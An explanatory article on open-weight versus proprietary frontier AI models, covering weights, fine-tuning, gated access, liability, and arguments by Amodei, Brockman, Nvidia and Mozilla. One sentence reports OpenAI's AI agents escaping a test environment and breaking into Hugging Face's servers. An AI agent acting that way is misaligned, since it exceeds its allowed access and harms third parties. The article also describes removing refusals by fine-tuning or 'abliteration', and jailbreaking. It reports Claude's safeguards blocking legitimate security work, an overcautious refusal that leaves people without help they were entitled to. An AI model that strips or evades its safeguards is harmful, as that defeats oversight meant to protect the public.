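# Open and proprietary frontier AI: safeguards, liability and the concentration of control

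## Open-weight and proprietary models, and who controls each

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Most of the strongest models in December 2026 are proprietary, or closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model on computers that it or a partner controls, and customers send requests to it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the leading closed models, while the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Tencent and DeepSeek. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about which arrangement is safer and which is fairer. The disagreement arises because whoever holds a model's weights can run the model and change it.

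### What weights are

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. The model's code sets the order of the calculations, and the weights are values used in them, so the same code with different weights gives different answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released for download on 4 November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), a report from a Vietnamese business site, the download is about 1.56 terabytes and running the model requires a server with around eight specialised Nvidia cards. That is too much for a household, but a mid-sized company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could manage it.

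Producing a model's weights costs far more than copying them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on any request without asking its developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, for tasks such as handling a minority language or writing up medical notes.

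Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon. This refusal behavior is a model-level safeguard because it is encoded in the weights, and people who have the weights can train it away. Some people use a quicker technique called abliteration, which removes the part of the model that produces refusals. Filters, monitoring and account bans are system-level safeguards, which operate outside the model and work only where the developer controls access.

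Publication is also permanent. Bengio and colleagues point out that a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, can take a model down, which deters casual users, but cannot remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version either. Developers can lose control of closed weights too, if someone steals them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

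### From service-only to fully open

Many arrangements are possible between a model that nobody outside the company may access and one released with everything needed to rebuild it.

Claude Fable is available only as a service. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 and now sells version 5.2. Anyone can open an account and use it through an app or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another), but customers never receive the weights. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning through the API, where the customer supplies the examples and the developer keeps the altered weights.

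Gated access limits a model to people or organisations that the developer has vetted. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic offers that model only to approved cyberdefenders and life scientists. Gated access can be the main difference between two products. According to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model, and Anthropic had lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos customers.

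The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are public, but the licence sets conditions on their use. CafeF reports that very large operators need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and cites one account that puts the threshold at $20 million in annual revenue. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 has a similar clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Such terms matter to a firm that Moonshot or Meta could sue, but they don't technically prevent anyone who has the weights from running the model.

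K2 Horizon, from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, goes furthest towards openness. MBZUAI (2026) announced it in September as "fully open", with weights, code, training data and methodology, and put the models and code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. But the release was not yet complete, as the developers wrote in the model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, that the data and the training code "will be released". Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 is a comparable public project, which CSCS (2026), the national supercomputing centre, released in July with two universities.

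Not every downloadable AI model is open source, though people often use the term for all of them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the data itself, since some data cannot legally be shared. Most open-weight models do not meet this definition. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, reviewed what leading developers had published and found that the training data and training code were private for Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek's R1,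 Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4.

Nobel and colleagues argue that "open" and "closed" are poor labels for a whole system, because each component can be open or closed separately. Their example is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company adds to every request and that shapes the tone and limits of the answers. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude, whose weights are secret, while OpenAI and Google keep theirs private. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, applies the same idea in its openness index, which gives up to 6 points for the availability of the model and up to 12 for transparency about how the developer made it. A developer that published its weights under the freest possible licence and disclosed nothing else would get a third of the points. The weights still matter more for control than the other components, because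 outsiders who have them can give the model different instructions, while a published system prompt only lets them read the company's.

### One request, two routes

An engineer at a bank might ask a model to find a flaw in the bank's payment software and write code proving that an intruder could exploit it. This is routine security work for the engineer, but a thief could send exactly the same request.

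With a hosted proprietary model, the engineer, who is the user, types the request into a coding tool. The tool belongs to the bank, which is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to work in a product or a workplace. The tool adds a system prompt and sends the text over the internet to the host, the company whose computers run the model. Anthropic hosts Claude itself and also sells it through other companies. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* page describes that model as a service on Amazon's Bedrock platform, where the customer accepts Amazon's terms as well as a licence for the model.

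The host knows which account sent the request. A filter can check the text before it reaches the model, the model may refuse because of its training, and another filter can check the answer. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly combine these layers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards on Fable 5 that block attempts to hack infrastructure and questions about sensitive biology, so the bank's engineer might well get a refusal. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that safeguards on advanced Claude models blocked Hugging Face staff from analyzing a break-in on their own servers, so the staff turned to open-weight models to help finish the job.

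According to Forrester, Anthropic also keeps records of exchanges with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to help it spot new kinds of attack and misuse spread over many requests. If the records show abuse, the company can close the account. It can also withdraw a model from all users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) carries a notice suspending access to both models on 12 June, three days after their launch.

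The bank could instead download an open-weight model, as the payments company Revolut did. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that 2,000 Revolut engineers programmed with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the company's own servers. The procedure is short for anyone with the hardware. The K2 Horizon model card gives a single command that loads the weights and starts a service, and its sample request goes to an address on the same machine. This setup would help the bank protect its secrets, because the engineer's question about the payment software would never leave the bank and the developer would not learn that anyone had asked it.

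On the open-weight route, the bank is both host and deployer, so it decides whether to install filters and keep logs. The refusals that the developer trained into the weights remain unless someone has removed them. Whoever does so is the modifier, a party with no real counterpart on the proprietary route, where nobody changes the weights except through the developer. The modifier may be the bank's own staff or a stranger who posted an altered model. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated".

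Many users of open-weight models will never own a server that can run them, but they can rent one. Artificial Analysis lists 19 companies that serve Kimi K3.1 Pro. A hosting company can see and refuse requests much as Anthropic can, but a customer it refuses can try another company on the list.

| Party | Hosted proprietary model | Open-weight model on a rented host | Open-weight model on the deployer's own servers |
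|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sets the trained-in refusals; as host, can also see, refuse and log requests, close accounts and withdraw the model | Sets the original refusals; sees nothing unless it is also the host | Sets the original refusals; sees nothing and cannot stop use |
| Host | Can see, refuse, log and stop requests, within its agreement with the developer | Can see, refuse, log and stop requests on its own machines only | Same party as the deployer |
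| Modifier | Works only through the developer's fine-tuning service, if there is one | Can remove refusals before the host loads the weights | Can remove refusals at any time |
| Deployer | Can filter, log and block inside its own product | Can do the same, and can switch hosts | Can see, refuse, log and stop everything |
| User | Depends on the deployer, host and developer | Depends on the deployer and host, or on the host alone | Depends on the deployer; a user who runs the model alone answers to nobody on the route |

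In the last column, whoever owns the server has every power over the request. For Revolut's engineers, the owner is their employer, which has security staff and answers to regulators, but the thief faces no outside check.

### Who the developers are

The main developers of closed models in December 2026 are the American companies Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok), formerly xAI.

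The order is different among open-weight developers. In late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* (a comparison of open-weight models) with a score of 46, followed by Tencent's Hy4 with 35, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 33 and GLM-5.3 with 32. The highest American entry, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, scored 31, and Mistral Large 4, from France's Mistral, scored 26. Alibaba, Xiaomi and Nvidia also publish weights. K2 Horizon, from the developer that discloses the most, scored 18, far behind the best models from developers that publish little beyond their weights. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a matter of months.

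Chinese open-weight models lead in use as well as in test scores. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over a year. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in promoting Chinese AI, but the figure comes from Hugging Face, an American company.

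Several firms offer both open-weight and proprietary models. Google sells access to Gemini and gives away the weights of its smaller Gemma models. It also signed the July 2026 open letter in which more than 70 companies asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019. SpaceXAI, then xAI, released the weights of Grok 1 but not those of Grok 4.1.

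Chinese firms also hold weights back, at least for a time. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service for twelve days before releasing the weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November 2026 without weights. Xataka reports that the company will publish them once it has finished strengthening the model's security, with no date set. Openness is therefore better judged by model and date than by company.

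Releasing a model's weights can also help its developer commercially. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, recounts that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could alone. Xataka notes that Chinese developers still charge for their own hosted versions, so the free download partly serves as advertising for a paid service.

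### The claims in dispute

The case for keeping frontier models proprietary combines three claims, and any one of them could hold while the others fail.

Supporters of proprietary models argue that a developer can protect the public better if it keeps the weights, because it can then filter requests, watch for misuse, ban accounts and correct the model after release.

The claim about liability is that courts and injured people know who should answer for harm when one identifiable company makes a model and controls access to it. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who is accountable once someone has modified an open-weight model.

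The resources claim is that frontier research costs so much that developers need the income from selling access in order to pay for it.

The counterclaim to all three is that proprietary control leaves a critical technology to a handful of firms and deepens existing inequalities. Xinhua writes that it creates "an oligopoly in which a few companies and nations monopolize AI's benefits and risks".

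## The case for keeping the most capable models proprietary

The claims about safeguards, liability and resources rest on five premises:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release.
2. Some capabilities help attackers more than defenders.
3. A developer that controls access can detect misuse and stop it.
4. Courts and regulators can hold a known firm with assets to account.
5. Sales of access pay for both frontier research and safety work.

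People draw several conclusions from these premises. Each conclusion needs only some of the five, but also a further assumption.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should study a model's dangers before publishing its weights | 1 | The model might be dangerous |
| Developers should sell access to some highly capable models without publishing the weights | 1, 2 and 3 | Attackers cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere |
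| Injured people have a better chance of redress when a model is proprietary | 4 | A firm that publishes weights is harder to hold to account than one that sells access |
| Developers are justified in keeping even harmless frontier models closed | 5 | No other source of money would pay for the same work |
| Governments should ban open-weight models as a category | 1, 2 and 3 | The danger extends to the whole category, and a ban would reach the people who would misuse the models |

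Most defenders of proprietary models argue for keeping only some models closed. That position fails if any of the first three premises fails. For instance, if a release helped defenders as much as attackers, it would matter much less that nobody could undo it. A ban on all open-weight models is much harder to justify, because premise 2 covers only some capabilities and many of these models lack them. The premises about liability and money don't depend on danger, so they apply equally to a harmless model.

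### The argument in 2023

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made an early version of the argument to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could help someone misuse biology. Some of the steps require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. Models at the time could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that in two to three years, models without proper safeguards would fill in all of them. Anthropic had trained Claude to resist such requests and built systems to find users who broke its rules. But a bad actor could avoid a careful company by building a model, stealing one, or repurposing an open model, if a powerful enough one existed.

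Near the end of the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal raised Meta's release of Llama. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Amodei telling the senators that a developer in control of a model can change it or revoke a user's access after misuse, but that after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands". He conceded that small and medium-sized open models were not seriously dangerous and that the risks from those already released were "relatively limited", but he worried about what would happen as open models grew. He said there might be ways to release weights that made the guardrails harder to remove, and he wanted Congress to challenge the advocates of openness to find them.

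The other two witnesses, both academics, agreed with him. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported open source throughout his scientific career, asked whether anyone would allow nuclear bombs to be open-sourced if they were software.

Two months later, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the argument at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Most of them came from universities and research institutes, and none listed an affiliation with an AI developer. They held that openness had so far brought substantial net benefits in most software and AI, but that the risks of opening some highly capable models likely to appear soon might outweigh the benefits. They argued that developers should not open those models, "at least not initially", though release might become safe later as society grew more resilient and safety methods improved.

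In their account of premise 1, they argue that an ordinary software update usually benefits the person who installs it, by fixing a fault or adding a feature, whereas a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability. A user who wants that ability therefore has a reason to keep the old version.

For premise 2 they drew on earlier work by the researchers Shevlane and Dafoe, who asked when publishing knowledge favours attack and when it favours defence. The answer depends on five things:

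- how likely each side was to get the knowledge anyway
- how well each side can absorb and apply it
- how many more people will work on defences after publication
- whether effective fixes exist
- how hard it is to spread those fixes

Publishing a flaw in ordinary software often helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers would probably have found it themselves, a patch usually fixes it, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Several of these conditions hold less well for AI models. Researchers often cannot tell what inside a model causes bad behaviour, their fixes tend to be partial, and many copies never receive them. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative because the balance varies with the model and its use.

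They also looked for other ways to get what people want from openness. To let outsiders find faults, a developer could admit independent auditors and pay members of the public who report problems. To help researchers, it could offer an API with deeper access to the model, or let them download the weights after a background check, with a unique fingerprint in each copy. To spread control over AI, companies could put major decisions to public deliberation or to democratically selected boards.

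Seger and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses of these substitutes. They suggested that an outside body might decide who gets access, because a company that chooses its own examiners will probably favour people who suit its market interests. Vetted downloads can also leak. Meta at first gave Llama's weights only to approved researchers, but the weights were on the public internet a week later. None of the other substitutes gives anyone a model that the developer cannot later take away.

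### Control, accountability and money

Anthropic has caught misuse that the developer of an open-weight model would probably never have seen. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and then strengthened its safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets. A limited number of those attempts succeeded, so premise 3 holds only in part even in a case Anthropic itself cites. The company also warned investors that attackers may get around its monitoring and that its checks on customers vary with how they buy access. How well such safeguards perform compared with those on open models needs to be tested.

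An attacker whom Anthropic turns away may switch to an open-weight model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post, argues that nearly all the defences Amodei proposes depend on bad actors not having the weights. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) wrote in June that there was little point in arguing over access to Anthropic's Mythos when freely available models had closed the gap. Even a short delay is useful if defenders use it to fix things, though less so as the lead of closed models shrinks. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, treats a lead of about six months as time to warn the public and prepare.

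Premise 4 does not cleanly separate open from closed developers. Stuart Russell, the third witness at the 2023 hearing, imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising buyers not to put too much of it in one place. Nobody would think the label freed the company from liability if a customer built a bomb, and Russell wanted the open-source community to consider whether it should be similarly liable. But Meta, the main example at the hearing, is as easy to identify as Anthropic and has plenty of assets. The difference is that a closed developer is still running the model when the harm occurs and may be able to tell from its records which account was responsible. The premise is therefore strongest where the alternative to a closed developer is an anonymous modifier or a developer the courts cannot reach.

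A firm that relies on this premise should also be willing to face lawsuits. Amodei has been consistent on that point. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom (*Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026), he proposed on 30 November that new safety rules should add to existing tort law, so that companies would remain liable for harm even when they had followed the rules.

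Premise 5 involves large sums. In 2023 Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a frontier model at $10 million to $100 million and cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. They expected nearly all advances at the frontier to come from the leading companies, however many people had access to open models. Amodei testified that being at the frontier also puts a company in a good position to develop safety techniques and to warn of new dangers early.

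Income from sales can pay for safety work, but it doesn't oblige a company to do any. InfoCom reports that Anthropic recently put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and assigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" that resulted. Seger and colleagues didn't think goodwill was enough, and suggested that the leading companies agree to spend a fixed share of profits or research time on safety. Companies can also pay for a strong model without selling access to it. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because its main aim is to sell chips.

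### Amodei's post of July 2026

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei referred to reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology firms signed a letter defending open weights, but Anthropic did not. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, this led White House adviser David Sacks and others to accuse Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

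Anthropic published Amodei's reply on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He thought this danger did not depend on whether the weights were open, since the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trained in secret for the Chinese army.

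He was also afraid that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights were potentially riskier than closed ones in this respect, because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not address this danger, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

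He also thought the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. He supported mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the companies' letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He compared that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American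 programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. He presented this as a worry and wanted testing before release to settle the question.

Biology is a bad case for defenders on Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, because remedies are slow to find and distribute. The timing of the danger is less clear. Amodei gave the Senate an estimate of two to three years, which ended in the month of this post, and he still wrote about the biological threat as something to come. Astral Codex Ten points out that most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and that the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. It expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, which would give governments a warning. But it concedes that the warning might never come, because attacks are so rare and AI progress is so fast.

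Astral Codex Ten also finds the phrase about dangerous capabilities ambiguous, since the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. Amodei did not explain in July what should happen to a model that failed its tests. His November proposals are firmer. InfoCom reports that they would allow a model's training or deployment to be blocked if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards. Such a rule could be harder for open-weight developers to meet, because they have fewer safeguards to offer, and might keep the strongest models closed without banning open-weight models as a category.

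### Brockman's warning about hacking

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument about hacking on 17 August 2026, weeks after OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. In *The Defender's Window*, he wrote that OpenAI had begun earlier that year to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage over attackers. Other companies had since released open-weight models only a few months behind. He thought the next one, due at the end of August, "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name it, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports that his link led to Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

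Test results give the warning some support. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent in Z.ai's own testing on CyberGym, which measures skill at finding and confirming software flaws. Anthropic's gated model, Claude Mythos 5, scored 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, which measures attacks on hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, more than double its predecessor's result but far below Mythos 5's 78 percent. GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model.

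The same article suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most severe outcome. The most capable proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. But Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, so its failures are little evidence of what the model Brockman had in mind can do.

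Brockman thought AI might eventually give defenders a lasting advantage over attackers. When he asked a publicly available OpenAI model to check his personal website, it found 13 security problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Premise 2 is therefore weaker for hacking than for biology, and his argument mainly supports giving defenders a head start.

### The commercial interest

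Hardly anyone prominent asks for a general ban on open-weight models. When Astral Codex Ten looked for the leaders of the opposition to open weights in August 2026, it found nobody who said they were one. Parts of the Trump administration leaned against open weights but had not explicitly asked for a full ban, and most AI safety organisations were quietly neutral. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* warns that without substantial progress on standards each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public", but the think tank also believes openness and safety can be compatible. OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's main closed-model rivals, signed the letter defending open weights after first abstaining.

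The companies that argue for closed models profit from selling them. Anthropic told investors that "substantially all of our revenue" came from its AI tools, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Cheap open models threaten that income. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, but it cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September.

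Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and wrote that this had never been his goal. He does support chip controls and action against distillation, which would also hold back the Chinese companies whose models are pushing prices down. Supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. Nvidia signed the letter, and cheap open models help it sell chips.

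Anthropic's financial interest in closed models is a reason to check its argument, but it doesn't make the premises false. Anyone can confirm that published weights can't be recalled. Bengio, Russell, and Seger and colleagues had no closed model to sell, and they reached similar conclusions about the most dangerous models.

The motive matters most where the public cannot check a company's claims. Amodei described Anthropic's biology research to the Senate only "at a very coarse level of detail", and offered senators a private briefing. There are good security reasons for such caution, but it means outsiders cannot verify the finding. They cannot verify monitoring either, because the developer holds the records and chooses which cases to publish. A company that sells closed models has reason to publicise the misuse it catches but little reason to publicise what it misses. Premises 2 and 3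 therefore need evidence from testers whom the developers neither choose nor pay.

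## The case against leaving frontier AI to a few firms

People who object to leaving frontier AI to a few firms often conflate four arguments. The security argument is that many outside testers find more flaws than one company can, and that a handful of providers are single points of failure. The competition argument is that rival suppliers lower prices and keep customers from getting stuck with one of them. The self-determination argument is that people and countries should own the systems they depend on. The justice argument is that control by a few reproduces existing inequalities. These arguments support different remedies. Three closed models competing on price might satisfy someone worried about cost, but would not satisfy someone who wants to own the model.

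### The open letter of July 2026

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, touches on all four. It appeared eight days after the launch of Kimi K3, while Washington was debating limits on Chinese models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter, but its public face was Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who shared it in his first post on X. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that two days earlier more than 200 startups had warned the administration that restrictions could create a monopoly among AI giants.

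The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They also say that open weights make suppliers compete and give customers control of their own data, and that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety. They defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted rules against unlawful copying. Their defense of distillation was pointed, because a White House official had that week accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026).

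The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Advocates of closed models start from the same facts, but the signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength.

Their requests to the government are modest. They want more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They do not ask Anthropic or OpenAI to publish anything, and Huang wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models.

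Twenty-five organisations initially signed the letter, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison put the number at 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft's later copy of the letter lists about 270 names, including Amazon, AMD and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

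### What the signatories stand to gain

Anyone who downloads a model needs a chip to run it on, and Nvidia sells most of those chips. Huang told investors in August that nearly all open models run on Nvidia hardware (Nvidia, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). The company's business in sovereign AI, computing capacity that countries build for themselves, had more than tripled in a year. Nvidia also plans to spend $26 billion over five years on its own open-weight models, a plan that The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* describes as partly a way to keep developers tied to its hardware.

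In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia chips. Even so, the main site for sharing open models would belong to the company that supplies most of the hardware for them. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalls that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down $500 million from Nvidia a year earlier and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

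Nvidia benefits from closed models too. It has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, and research cited in Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026) suggests that it doesn't mind which of them succeeds as long as they buy its chips.

NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs it little and undercuts rivals who charge. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and returned to open weights in August, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that AI's biggest risk is one entity having too much control, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). It is harder to explain by self-interest why Google and OpenAI signed, since both sell access to closed models, but signing left them free to keep their best models closed.

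### Security and the comparison with software

The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a wide community of researchers would find more of the faults. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, develops the point in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but thinks such grave dangers are a reason to have more researchers working on them. He regards safety as a matter of correcting errors, and thinks medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions.

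One worry about relying on a few AI providers is that each becomes a single point of failure. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the open-model developer Reflection, puts three providers' share of US enterprises' AI use through APIs at roughly 88 percent. If one of them goes down, every product that relies on it alone goes down too. A bank that holds a copy of an open model's weights can keep running the model whatever happens to its developer.

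Open weights help less against a hidden defect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A flaw trained into one of these models would be present in every copy.

Much of the security argument rests on the record of open-source software. When programmers find a flaw in published code, they can read the faulty lines, work out why they fail and write a correction. Other programmers can check the correction before users install it.

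Weights are much harder to read. Kimi K3 consists of 2.8 trillion numbers, and none of them is a readable rule such as "refuse to help with weapons". A model's behaviour depends on many of these numbers together, so a researcher who has all of them may see that the model misbehaves and still not find the cause. As Seger and colleagues noted, fixes also tend to be partial, and many copies never receive them.

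For anyone trying to repair a model, its weights are more like a compiled program than source code. The closest equivalent to source code is the training data and the code that processed it. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the open-source definition requires.

Outside testers do find flaws in open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards. But the weakness remains in each copy until the organisation running it installs a better version or adds its own protection.

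The comparison with software is stronger for research than for repair. With the weights, researchers can record a model's internal calculations as it answers, switch parts of it off to see what changes, and retrain a copy. They can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a company that hosts a model may alter or retire it mid-study. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, gives the example of Pythia, a model from the non-profit EleutherAI that helps researchers understand how AI models work. Of this year's research papers that used a single family of models, 44 percent used open models, according to a study cited by NDTV.

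Amodei rejected the letter's claim about safeguards, but in his July post for Anthropic he pointed to promising work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that could make open-weight models safer.

These are good reasons for researchers to have some strong open models. They are weaker reasons to release the strongest ones immediately, since much of the research can use slightly older models. But researchers cannot use older models to study dangers that appear only in the newest, and Konwinski complains that universities essentially cannot get access to state-of-the-art systems. Giving vetted researchers deeper access, as Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023, would address part of that complaint, but the developer would still choose whom to admit.

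### Mozilla on revoking access

Defenders of closed models stress that a lab can cut off an abuser. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that this works only on a lab's own customers, because revocation is part of the API contract and not of the model. The people Amodei fears, he writes, "were never customers". Most of the labs that publish frontier-class weights are outside the US government's reach, and two million open models are already on Hugging Face, so Krikorian concludes that there is no single kill switch.

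Amodei is right that no American company or agency can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. But some of the people he fears have used Anthropic's service, including the Chinese state-sponsored group that the company caught in 2025. Attackers who were never customers have no access to a closed model unless they steal it.

Krikorian's argument therefore depends on whether an attacker can get a model nearly as good elsewhere. Mozilla itself estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. A ban would barely affect a scammer who needs only last year's capabilities. It would matter more to someone attacking well-defended systems, because a few months' difference in capabilities may decide whether the attack works.

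### Competition

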